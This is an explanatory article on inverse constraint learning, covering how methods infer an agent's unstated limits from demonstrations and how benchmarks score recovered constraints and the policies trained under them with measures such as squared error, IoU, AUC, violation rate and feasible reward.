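# Benchmarks and recovery metrics for inverse constraint learning

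## What inverse constraint learning recovers and what a test can check

Inverse constraint learning is a branch of machine learning that infers the unstated limits on an agent's behaviour from records of what the agent did. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for the dust it collects. Most of the dust lies in one corner of the room and nothing blocks the way, but the robot never goes there in a hundred recorded runs. An observer who knows what earns the robot its reward will infer that the corner is off limits, because the robot passed up reward by avoiding it. Without knowing anything about the reward, the observer could infer very little, since the robot might have no use for the corner.

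Such inferences are useful because people rarely write down all their limits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in someone else's kitchen. Nobody tells the friend not to break the plates, and the same rule applies when the friend does the dishes. A household robot would also need this rule, and its owner would probably forget to state it.

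The demonstrator, which papers usually call the "expert", is the human or trained agent whose behaviour supplies the data. The true constraint is the limit that the demonstrator obeyed, and the recovered constraint is the method's output. Testing such a method is difficult because a wrong constraint can still produce the right behaviour.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work models the demonstrator with a constrained Markov decision process. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A constraint function $c(s,a)$ attaches a cost to each state and action, and high cost marks what the agent should avoid. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

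$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon .$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs of the policy. The budget $\epsilon$ is the highest average total cost a policy can incur and still satisfy the constraint. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning searches for $\pi$ given $c$, while inverse constraint learning searches for $c$ given $r$ and some runs of a good $\pi$.

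A constraint is hard or soft depending on whether its budget applies to every run or to the average over runs. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A policy that uses nothing in half its runs and 6 units in the other half averages 3 units, so it satisfies the soft constraint but breaks the hard one in half its runs. A violation rate, the share of test episodes in which a policy breaks the true constraint, therefore means little unless we know which kind of constraint the demonstrator followed.

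When costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, because the average cost can be zero only if (almost) every cost is zero. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an intermediate version, in which the total cost of a run must stay under a positive threshold with probability 1. Another intermediate version requires the agent to stay inside a safe set with some high probability. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a well-chosen cumulative cost can guarantee that probabilistic requirement, but the two formulations are not equivalent.

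Hard constraints suit deterministic environments. Gaurav and colleagues argue that in stochastic environments an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, so a soft constraint is a more sensible model. Implementation also makes the distinction between hard and soft constraints less clear. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) set out to learn hard constraints, but their neural network never outputs a cost of exactly zero. No policy would satisfy a zero budget, so they train with a very small positive one.

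### The inference loop

Most methods alternate between training a policy to maximise the reward under the current guess at the constraint and adjusting that guess by comparing the policy with the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small grid world in which the reward favours the shortest path to a goal. With no constraint, the agent goes straight there. The demonstrator took a detour, so the method marks the cells on the straight path as forbidden. The retrained agent finds another short cut, the method forbids that one too, and this repeats until the agent's path matches the demonstrator's.

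Gaurav and colleagues write the adjustment step as an optimisation. Let $J(\pi,c)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ under constraint $c$, let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrator's policy, and let $\Pi$ be the collection of all policies trained so far. The new constraint is

$$c \leftarrow \arg\max_{c}\; \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi,c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E,c) \le \epsilon .$$

The method chooses the constraint that maximizes the lowest constraint value among the learner's past policies, while keeping the demonstrator's value within the allowed limit. Other methods get a similar effect with a classifier. In the version described in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the constraint is a classifier that learns to distinguish the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits.

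Gaurav and colleagues prove that, if only one policy earns the demonstrator's reward, their loop converges to a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator. They do not prove that $c$ approaches the true constraint. The theorem holds because, in the long run, the loop makes everything infeasible except what the demonstrator did. The practical algorithm replaces the minimum over past policies with a weighted mixture of them, which loses the convergence guarantee, although it still converged in their experiments.

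### Why methods fix the reward and look for the smallest constraint

If the cleaning robot avoids the corner, the corner may be forbidden, or dust from it may be worth less than the observer thought. Methods take the reward as known mainly because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same runs. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a similar ambiguity in the opposite problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward is not. Without constraints, a standard method can identify the reward up to a well-understood family of harmless changes, but this result fails once a safety constraint binds.

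Anwar and colleagues also give a practical reason for assuming the reward is known. They argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write as a reward. This seems fair for a robot that has to reach a goal, but it is a stronger assumption for human behaviour. If the assumed reward is wrong, the method will tend to infer a constraint that the demonstrators weren't following.

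Fixing the reward still leaves far too many answers. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a probability model in which a demonstrator picks higher-reward trajectories exponentially more often. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrated trajectories $\xi$ with total rewards $R(\xi)$, and a candidate set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs that rules out none of them,

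$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)} .$$

The product does not depend on $C$. Forbidding more trajectories can only shrink $Z(C)$ and raise the probability of the data, so the best-scoring constraint forbids every state and action absent from the demonstrations, and a robot under it could do little except repeat what was demonstrated.

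The smallest-constraint principle is therefore to choose the constraint that forbids least while still explaining the data. Scobee and Sastry start from an empty set and add one state, action or feature at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour. They stop when a further addition barely improves the fit. The stopping threshold matters a good deal, and in their grid world a lower threshold produced more false constraints. Anwar and colleagues extended the idea to continuous states with a penalty that pushes a neural network towards labelling behaviour as allowed. The principle is only a tie-breaking rule, though, and the constraints a demonstrator really obeys may forbid much more than the smallest set that explains a few runs.

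### What the demonstrations leave open

Even perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy would not fully determine the constraints. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, divide state-action pairs into three cases. If the demonstrator takes an action, it is acceptable. If the demonstrator declines an action that would have earned more, the action must carry extra cost. If the declined action would have earned no more, reward alone can explain the choice, and the action may be either forbidden or allowed. Scobee and Sastry encountered this third case in a test where agents crossed a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The true constraints included a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents making that crossing would rarely move that way even without the ban, and the method never found it. The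 size of the costs is also undetermined, because doubling both the cost function and the budget allows exactly the same policies. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the budget in advance. Under a hard constraint, any positive cost on a forbidden action has the same effect.

Newer methods try to gather more evidence about the constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) introduces a procedure that chooses start and goal positions so that the resulting demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a learned dynamics model to generate higher-reward behaviour near the demonstrations, and treat it as synthetic evidence of what the demonstrator had to avoid. Neither approach helps much in places that no available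 task gives anyone a reason to visit.

### Three claims that a test may support

The most ambitious claim is that the recovered constraint matches the true one. A test of this claim compares the two functions directly, for instance by averaging their squared difference over a grid of states. Researchers disagree about whether exact recovery is worth aiming for. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that it is, because in safety-critical settings an explicit map of the unsafe set is more useful than a softened penalty. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery "a red herring on realistic problems". Their sufficient condition for it, which fixes the constraint only up to scale, requires as many distinct optimal demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, none of them a mixture of the others. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, that is 648 policies.

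In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the set of all states from which violating the true constraint is inevitable, which is larger than the constraint itself. For a driver steering between trees, the true constraint is the trees, and the larger set also includes every position and speed from which a crash has become inevitable. A driver who avoids the larger set behaves identically to one who avoids only the trees. A mismatch with the true constraint is therefore not always a defect in the method, and may be the best answer that safe demonstrations allow.

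A more modest claim is that a policy trained under the recovered constraint behaves safely in the same task. To test this, the tester runs the policy and counts how often it breaks the true constraint. This claim has stronger theoretical support. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint lies in the class the method searches, some round of their loop yields a constraint under which the trained policy earns at least the demonstrator's reward. They also prove that this policy's cost under the true constraint exceeds the demonstrator's by an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. A policy can meet both conditions even if the recovered constraint is wrong. For example, a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator did not do could get a perfect score on this test.

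People who want to reuse a constraint care most about the remaining claim, that it keeps a new policy safe in another task, body or environment. Good behaviour in the original task does not establish this. Here is an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, with numbers added. A short path through some state earns 10, a detour around it earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. One learner concludes that the state is forbidden. Another attaches a penalty of 1.5 to it, so that the short path nets 8.5. Both learners take the detour, and no test in this environment can tell them apart. If the detour's reward then drops to 8, the learner with the constraint still takes it, but the learner with the penalty takes the short path through the forbidden state.

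Safety on new tasks does not strictly require an exact match either. Kim and colleagues show that if the new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the method has seen enough old tasks, the policies will be about as safe as the demonstrators on average. The guarantee covers new rewards with the same dynamics, so it does not apply when the robot's body changes. Both claims about policies also depend on the forward learner, the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains them, because a poor one can produce a policy that violates even a perfectly recovered constraint.

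### Why benchmarks plant a constraint

All three tests need the true constraint, if only to count violations of it, and nobody knows the true constraint for everyday human behavior. Human drivers, for example, keep to an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap that shift with traffic, weather and social norms in ways no one can specify exactly.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by supplying the constraint themselves. They add a rule to the environment, such as a region that a simulated robot must not enter, and assign a cost of 1 to a violation and 0 otherwise. They train an agent with access to the rule, record its runs, and by default keep only the runs without a violation. The method under test receives the recordings and the reward but not the rule. Even in their highway environments, which are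 built from recorded traffic, they score methods against speed and distance limits that they chose.

Planting a constraint makes a test less realistic. The constraint is usually simple, and the demonstrator is usually another trained agent, whose runs may not earn the most reward possible. Scobee and Sastry ran one small experiment with human demonstrators and a known constraint, in which 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the walkers' reward beforehand from people crossing the same space when it was empty. Their method detected an obstacle in the middle of the room. It left some of the blocked cells unmarked, because the cells it did mark already made visits to the others unlikely, and it marked three cells that were empty.

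## Scoring the recovered constraint against the true one

The designers of a benchmark write its constraint, so a tester can measure how far the recovered constraint differs from the true one. This comparison gives the most direct evidence that a method found the rule and didn't merely reproduce the behaviour. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on choices that have little to do with the method.

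### Squared error over a grid

Gaurav and colleagues use the constraint mean squared error. Write $c$ for the true constraint, $\hat c$ for the recovered one, and $G$ for a grid of evenly spaced states or state-action pairs. Then

$$\text{CMSE} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\big(c(x)-\hat c(x)\big)^2 .$$

In their benchmarks, the true constraint is 1 at forbidden points and 0 elsewhere. The last layer of their network limits its output to between 0 and 1, so the error also lies in that range. For a 7-by-7 grid world, $G$ is the 49 cells. For CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track, $G$ pairs each of 49 positions with two actions, push left and push right. For two simulated walking robots, $G$ is 101 points on a line, from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1.

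An error of 0.3 can be good or bad, depending on how much of the grid is forbidden. A useful baseline is an empty map, which gives every point a cost of 0 and so has an error equal to the forbidden share of the grid. One of the CartPole tasks forbids every position to the left of 0.2, which is 26 of the 49 points, so an empty map scores 0.53. The other forbids pushing outward near either end of the track, and an empty map scores 0.31. The robots must not go below −1, which rules out 40 of the 101 points, so an empty map scores 0.40. When Gaurav and colleagues ran the earlier method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) on one of these robots, it scored 0.41, no better than an empty map.

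### Counting forbidden cells

Other measures treat both constraints as sets. Let $F$ be the set of cells that the true constraint forbids and $\hat F$ the set that the recovered constraint forbids. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap\hat F|}{|\hat F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap\hat F|}{|F|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|F\cap\hat F|}{|F\cup\hat F|}.$$

Precision is the share of cells marked as forbidden that are truly forbidden, and recall is the share of truly forbidden cells that the method marked. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cells forbidden in both the recovered and true maps by the number forbidden in at least one of them, so it reaches 1 only when the two sets of forbidden cells are identical.

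Scobee and Sastry report a "false positive rate", which they define as the share of selected constraints that are not constraints of the true system. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision. The usual false-positive rate is the share of *allowed* cells that the method wrongly marked, which can be far lower for the same map. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

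Scobee and Sastry also count constraints rather than cells, so a banned action counts once even though it removes a move from every state. Their false positive rate ignores omissions, so it doesn't reflect that their method never found the ban on moving up and to the left. They plotted this rate beside a measure of how closely the predicted behaviour fitted the demonstrations. In their 9-by-9 grid, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, the fit could be very close while the false positive rate was high, so a close fit did not ensure that the recovered constraints were correct.

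### Three maps of the same grid

Suppose a 7-by-7 grid has 3 forbidden cells, each with a cost of 1. Map A marks those 3 cells and 6 safe ones. Map B marks no cells. Map C marks only the 3 forbidden cells but gives each a cost of 0.5. The set measures below count a cell as marked if its cost is positive.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 6/49 = 0.122 | 3/49 = 0.061 | 0.75/49 = 0.015 |
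| Precision | 1/3 | undefined | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Intersection over union | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of allowed cells wrongly marked | 6/46 = 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The empty map, Map B, has half the squared error of Map A. Yet a robot that obeys Map A stays out of every forbidden cell, perhaps with some needless detours, while Map B gives it no protection. This happens because squared error penalizes a false mark as much as a missed cell, and forbidden cells are rare. A map that finds every forbidden cell still scores worse than an empty map once its false marks outnumber the forbidden cells.

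Map A's false-positive rate is 6/9, or 0.67, by Scobee and Sastry's definition and 0.13 by the usual one. Map B marks nothing, so its precision is zero divided by zero, and a paper has to state what it reports in that case.

The direction of an error matters just as much when a method recovers a single number. In some tests, Zhang and colleagues assume that the form of the constraint is known and only its threshold is missing, so they can compare thresholds directly. One simulated robot had to stay above position −3. Their method recovered a threshold of −2.05, and a rival method recovered −3.99. The errors are almost the same size, 0.95 and 0.99, but the first threshold only rules out some safe positions, while the second lets the robot go almost a full unit into the forbidden region.

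### The weighted overlap measure

IoU is 0 for any two sets that don't overlap, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the grid. Computer-vision researchers introduced generalized IoU to distinguish these cases. It starts with the IoU and subtracts the fraction of $Z$ that neither set covers, where $Z$ is the smallest convex region containing both sets. Neighbouring sets therefore score higher than distant ones. The result lies between −1 and 1.

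Yue and colleagues wanted a version that also reflects the size of the costs, and call theirs weighted generalized IoU, or WGIoU. First, they divide both cost functions by the smallest positive value in either of them, so that every entry is 0 or at least 1. Call the results $c^*$ and $\hat c^*$. If the two maps overlap, the score is

$$\text{WGIoU}=\frac{\sum_x \hat c^*(x)\,c^*(x)}{\sum_x \max\{\hat c^*(x),\;c^*(x),\;\hat c^*(x)\,c^*(x)\}},$$

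and if they don't, it is $\exp\!\big(-\sum_x\max\{\hat c^*(x),c^*(x)\}\big)-1$. (The published formula puts the product summed over all cells inside the maximum. Taken literally, that would hold even a perfect map on 49 cells to 1/49 at most, so the cell-by-cell product is almost certainly what they intended.)

This works well on the three maps. Map A scores 1/3, the same as its plain IoU. Map C scores 1, because the rescaling removes the factor of a half. Map B scores $e^{-3}-1$, or about −0.95.

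WGIoU leaves the convex region out of its formula, so when two maps don't overlap, the distance between them no longer affects the score. Once the recovered map marks exactly the right cells, the score is 1 however wrong their relative costs are. A more serious problem is that a map with no information about which cells are forbidden can score well. If a map gives all 49 cells a cost of 0.01, dividing by 0.01 turns the three true costs into 100 each, and the score is 300/346, or 0.87. If the same map has a cost of 1 everywhere, it scores 3/49, or 0.06. Yue and colleagues report the measure only for grid worlds, where a table of costs can contain exact zeros. A neural network with a squeezed output never reaches zero, and could get a high WGIoU just by keeping all its costs small.

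### Where to cut a continuous cost

Precision, recall and plain IoU all need a threshold that separates forbidden cells from allowed ones. Map C scores perfectly with a threshold of 0.4 but has a recall of 0 with a threshold of 0.6. When the budget is positive, a cell may be neither forbidden nor freely allowed. With a budget of 0.99, for example, a cell with a cost of 0.5 can be visited once but not twice. These set measures therefore suit hard constraints better than soft ones.

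To compare methods whose costs are on different scales, Zhang and colleagues evaluate each recovered constraint for four small mazes on a 161-by-161 grid of positions and call a position unsafe if its cost is above the 85th percentile on that grid. This removes the effect of scale, and no method can gain by choosing a favorable threshold. But every method then marks about 15% of the maze as unsafe, whatever it learned. If the true obstacles cover 30% of a maze, the best possible IoU is 0.5, and if they cover 5%, it is 0.33. A constraint that would block nearly the whole maze also gets the same score as one that would block almost nothing if both rank the positions in the same order.

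The area under the ROC curve (AUC) also avoids the cut. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden state has a higher cost than a randomly chosen allowed state, with ties counting as half. On the 49 cells, Map A gets 0.93, Map B gets 0.5, which is chance level, and Map C gets 1. In their robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues report AUC and an admission rate, which is the share of recorded transitions that the recovered constraint allows when they cut the cost at zero. They compare this rate with the share that the true constraint allows, and they use the same cut to train policies.

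Their results show why a tester needs both AUC and admission rate. One stripped-down version of their method, trained only on synthetic examples of bad behaviour, had the highest average AUC of all the versions they tried, at 0.78, but its admission rate was 0 in all five tasks, meaning it rejected every state. Another version, trained only to treat the demonstrations as safe, admitted 47% of transitions in a hopping-robot task, close to the true 45%, but its AUC was 0.51, so it chose them more or less at random. The full method had an average AUC of 0.75, and its admission rate differed from the true one by 0.12 on average.

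Zhang and colleagues also report a "precision" of 0.92 or more, but they define it differently from the precision above, as the share of their synthetic bad runs that break the true constraint at least once. This measures the quality of the training data, and a method could still learn a poor constraint from excellent data.

### Which states to average over

The average error over a grid depends on how far the grid extends. Suppose a method places the robots' limit at −1.5 instead of −1. On the grid from −5 to 5, it gets 5 of 101 points wrong, an error of 0.050. On a grid from −10 to 10, the same mistake gives 5 wrong points out of 201, an error of 0.025. Errors from different grids are therefore not comparable, and any method looks better when the grid is extended to include more points that it classifies correctly.

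A uniform grid also gives states that no agent would ever reach the same weight as states that matter. The general form of the error is $\sum_x w(x)\,(c(x)-\hat c(x))^2$, where the tester chooses weights $w$ that sum to 1. Weighting states by how often the demonstrator visits them would work badly, because a demonstrator that obeys a hard constraint never enters a forbidden cell. Those cells would get no weight, and the empty map would score a perfect 0. It makes more sense to weight by the visits of an agent that ignores the constraint, because that puts the weight on states where pursuing the reward leads an agent to violate it. The AUC figures above come close to this, since Zhang and colleagues calculate them on transitions from policies that often violate the constraint.

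A simpler fix is to average the error separately over the forbidden cells and the allowed cells, then take the mean of the two. Map A then has an error of 0.065 and Map B has 0.5, which puts them in the right order. Reporting both averages would be better, since it also shows whether a method misses forbidden cells or wrongly forbids allowed ones.

### Scale and budget

Map C's cost of 0.5 is a mistake only under some budgets. If the true budget is 0.99, a single visit to a forbidden cell costs 1 and exceeds the budget. Under Map C the same visit costs 0.5, so the agent may enter once. But if the budget is also halved, to 0.495, Map C allows exactly the same policies as the true constraint. A metric should therefore score the constraint together with its budget, because squared error on the constraint alone is the same in both cases.

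Gaurav and colleagues note that fixing the budget in advance loses nothing as long as the learned function can take arbitrary values. However, their network's output never exceeds 1. To rule out a short cut, the method has to make the short cut's total cost exceed the budget. With a budget of 0.99, one cell with a cost near 1 is enough. If the agent passes through each cell only once, a budget of 2.99 requires high costs on at least three cells of the path, and a budget of 5.99 requires at least six, even if the true constraint forbids only one.

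Gaurav and colleagues tried these three budgets on their two grid worlds. They expected higher budgets to increase the error and spread high costs over more cells, and they concluded from maps of the recovered constraints that this happened. They give no error figures for the two higher budgets. Their maps are also averages over five training runs, which can make a method look more accurate than its separate runs, because mistakes that differ from run to run partly cancel. The squared error of an averaged map is never larger than the average squared error of the separate maps, and is usually smaller.

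A tester who wants to ignore scale can multiply the recovered constraint by the factor that brings it closest to the true one, $\alpha=\sum_x c(x)\hat c(x)\,/\sum_x \hat c(x)^2$. For Map C this factor is 2, and the error falls to 0. For Map A it is 1/3, and the error falls to 2/49, or 0.041. No factor helps Map B, whose error stays at 0.061. The three maps are now in a sensible order. But this score no longer checks whether the method's scale and budget are consistent, so the tester has to check that separately, for instance by training a policy with both.

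The choice of budget can also give the method information about the hidden constraint. This happens when a tester tries several budgets and keeps the one with the lowest error against that constraint. The tester should choose the budget using only the demonstrations, or report every budget tried.

### Which inputs the constraint network receives

In the robot tests of Gaurav and colleagues, the constraint network receives only the coordinate on which the true constraint depends, so it only has to learn the right threshold for one number. A walking robot's full state also includes joint angles and velocities, and in the versions that Zhang and colleagues use, it has 18 numbers for one robot and 27 for another. A network that received all of them might penalize a joint speed that happens to differ between the demonstrator and the learner, an error that can't occur when the constrained coordinate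 is the only input.

Gaurav and colleagues tried to keep the network the same for the rival methods, so their comparison is still reasonable. A low error in these tests is good evidence that a method can locate a limit once someone has specified which quantity is limited. It is much weaker evidence that the method could identify that quantity by itself, which may be the harder part with real demonstrators.

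Giving the network more inputs also makes scoring harder. A grid with ten values for each of 18 inputs would have $10^{18}$ points, so the tester has to sample states or take a slice. In the mazes of Zhang and colleagues, the state consists of position and velocity, and the method is not told that only position matters. They calculate IoU for an agent at rest. This choice is lenient but defensible because, as Qadri and colleagues showed, a method may recover every state from which a violation is inevitable. For a fast-moving agent, those states include positions well short of the obstacle. An agent at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so at zero velocity the larger set contains only the obstacle. The slice therefore doesn't penalise a method for learning the larger set, but it also doesn't test the costs the method assigns to a moving agent.

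### The lowest error a method could reach

A high error can mean that the method inferred the wrong constraint, or that its network was too small to represent the right one. To separate these explanations, Gaurav and colleagues run a supervised-fit check. They take the same network, give it the true constraint's value as a label, and train it directly to minimise the squared error. There are no demonstrations and no policy involved. The error that remains is an estimate of the lowest error that any method could reach with that network. (They call it a lower bound. Strictly, training may stop short of the best fit, so the real minimum could be slightly lower.)

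The network in their main experiments has two hidden layers of 64 units, and it fitted the true constraint with an error of 0.00 in all six environments they checked. Any error above that in their results must therefore come from the inference. Smaller networks did worse. One with a single hidden layer of 64 units had an error of 0.06 in one grid world and 0.09 in the other, although its error was no more than 0.02 in the CartPole and robot tasks. With that network, even a perfect inference method could produce an error of 0.09 in the second grid world. The check takes little work, and anyone who changes the network or the planted constraint should repeat it.

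Unlike the supervised fit, which has labels for every cell, an inference method has only demonstrations, and some forbidden cells leave no trace in those. If a wall two cells thick blocks the short route to a goal, forbidding either layer is enough to explain the demonstrator's detour. A method that looks for the smallest constraint will therefore mark only one layer, with a recall of 0.5. Yue and colleagues saw this effect in two of their four grid worlds, where WGIoU levelled off below 1 because the missing constraints did not change the demonstrator's best behaviour. A tester can allow for this by scoring the method a second time, against only the forbidden cells needed to explain the demonstrations. If the error is high on the full constraint and near zero on this reduced one, the method has found everything it could infer from the demonstrations, and better results will require different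 ones.

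## Scoring the policy trained under the recovered constraint

Many published tests judge a recovered constraint by running the policy trained under it and checking each episode against the true constraint. Liu and colleagues report the violation rate and the feasible reward from such runs in their benchmark, and later papers often report the same pair.

These numbers are popular because the tester can compute them without inspecting the recovered constraint. This helps with the simulated ant in that benchmark, whose state of 113 numbers is far too large for a grid. Counting violations requires only a policy and a way to check the true rule, so it also works when a method's output has no cost function to compare. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) recovers constraints as logical formulas about the order of events, such as "avoid blue until reaching green". *Learning to maintain safety through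 expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains a safe policy without inferring an explicit constraint, and can still compare it with methods that infer one.

### Violation rate

The violation rate is the share of test episodes in which the policy breaks the true constraint at least once. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) uses this definition, as does *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), with 100 test episodes by default.

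Other papers use "violation rate" for a different quantity. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports rates averaged over all steps. If a robot breaks a rule in one step of a 1,000-step episode, the episode counts as a violation under the episode definition, but the step average is 0.1%. If every step independently carries a 0.1% risk, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes will contain a violation, compared with about 10% of 100-step episodes. The robot tasks of Liu and colleagues last between 100 and 1,000 steps, so two tasks with the same episode violation rate can have very different risks per step.

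The violation rate also doesn't measure how serious a violation was, so Cho and colleagues add a severity score. This is the average amount by which episodes fall short of satisfying the true rule, with episodes that satisfy it counted as zero. In one of their tasks, a robot gripper has to keep a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. When they tilted the hole to new angles, their policies broke the rule in 63.3% of episodes, but the severity score was very low. They attribute the high rate partly to counting every violation equally, however small, and partly to the forward learner, which softens the constraint in favour of reward. Whether a small violation matters depends on the rule, since a robot can usually drift a centimetre over a line on the floor safely, but not if the line marks the top of a staircase.

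Counting violating episodes also doesn't measure how long the agent spends in violation. A robot that touches the forbidden region once counts the same as one that spends the whole episode there. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead report the total cost per episode, which keeps growing while the agent is in violation.

Total cost is also the natural measure for a soft constraint, for which the violation rate can be a poor fit. In a CartPole task, Gaurav and colleagues forbid positions left of 0.2, but the cart may start in that region and have to drive out, so they set a budget of 50. Every episode that starts there contains a violation, even if the agent knows the true constraint and follows it as well as possible.

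If a task has several constraints, the tester should report a violation rate for each. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching* uses a simulated robot with limits on speed, tilt and hip velocity. A standard reinforcement learning agent had an average violation rate of 0.1% for speed and 43% for tilt, a difference that one combined rate would not show. Across the methods tested, speed violations also correlated more strongly with reward (0.33 to 0.81) than tilt violations did (−0.27 to 0.22). Faster movement earned more reward, so obeying the speed limit meant giving some up.

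### Two definitions of feasible reward

A policy can earn extra reward by breaking the constraint, which makes its total reward misleading. Feasible reward excludes reward that depends on a violation, but researchers define it in more than one way. Liu and colleagues give two definitions in the same paper. Their main text counts the reward that the agent collects before it violates any constraint, which includes the early part of a violating episode. The captions to their results count only the reward from trajectories without a violation. The first can be called "reward before violation" and the second "clean-episode reward". Clean-episode reward also has two versions, because a tester can drop the violating episodes or count each as zero.

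Suppose policy P runs for ten episodes. In five it obeys the constraint and earns a reward of 600 each time, and in the other five it earns 900 before breaking the constraint. Policy Q also runs for ten episodes, never breaks the constraint, and earns 650 in each.

| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 50% | 0% |
| Reward before violation | 750 | 650 |
| Clean-episode reward, violating episodes dropped | 600 | 650 |
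| Clean-episode reward, violating episodes count as zero | 300 | 650 |

P scores higher than Q on reward before violation but lower on both versions of clean-episode reward. A reader who knows the violation rate $v$ can convert between the last two rows, since counting violating episodes as zero multiplies the clean-episode average by $1-v$. Reward before violation cannot be converted to either row this way.

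The results published by Liu and colleagues fit the definition in their text, which counts the reward collected before a violation. In their Biased Pendulum task, a cart earns more reward on the left but must not go past −0.015. The policy trained with GACL, a method that adds a learned penalty to the reward, violated this constraint in 100% of episodes and had a feasible reward of 0.85. If feasible reward counted only episodes without violations, it would be zero or undefined here. Each step gives a reward of at least 0.1, so the cart must have crossed the limit after fewer than nine steps on average, out of a possible 100. Hugessen and colleagues also use reward before violation, but divide it by the demonstrator's return to average over tasks with different reward scales.

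All three calculations can mislead. Reward before violation depends on timing, so an agent that breaks the constraint at step 990 of 1,000 loses almost no reward. Dropping the violating episodes favours a policy that is safe only from easy starting positions, because those are the episodes that remain. Counting them as zero fails when rewards can be negative. In the highway test with a speed limit, GACL had an average feasible reward of about −19, so a violating episode counted as zero would have scored better than that average. It seems safest to publish the total reward as well and state which definition of feasible reward the paper uses.

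### Reading the numbers together

An agent can achieve a low violation rate by doing very little. On the simulated Walker robot, GACL had no violations but a feasible reward of only 28, while another method had a feasible reward of 127 and violations in 19% of episodes. An episode in this task ends when the robot loses its balance, so a robot that fell over immediately would also have no violations. In Cho and colleagues' task of wiping a surface with a roller, an imitation method broke the rule less often than the other rival methods, but in new environments it frequently got stuck at the starting point.

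Papadopoulos and Vouros report a starker case with a simulated car. An agent trained without any constraint had an average cost of 299 per episode. VICRL, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, reduced this to 35, the lowest cost of any trained agent in that task. However, its reward was −14.12, while a human demonstrator earned 14.11 with zero cost. Ranking the trained agents by cost alone would therefore put VICRL first, even though it failed at the task.

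A high reward is equally suspect. Cho and colleagues divide the policy's total reward by the demonstrator's and interpret scores above 1 as a sign that the policy is at least partly ignoring the constraint. This is usually right when the demonstrator is close to optimal. But Liu and colleagues found that a policy could outperform the demonstrator in some easier environments, so a score above 1 can also mean that the demonstrator was mediocre. The violation rate helps distinguish between these explanations.

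Even together, the numbers are hard to interpret without reference policies. Liu and colleagues train one agent with no constraint, using PPO, and another with the true constraint, using PPO-Lagrange, the constrained version of PPO. The unconstrained agent gives the violation rate to expect if a method has learned nothing, so a method that only matches that rate has not shown that it learned anything. The agent with the true constraint shows roughly what the forward learner can achieve when the inference is perfect. Liu and colleagues chose constraints that an agent can break to earn more reward, so that the two agents would behave differently.

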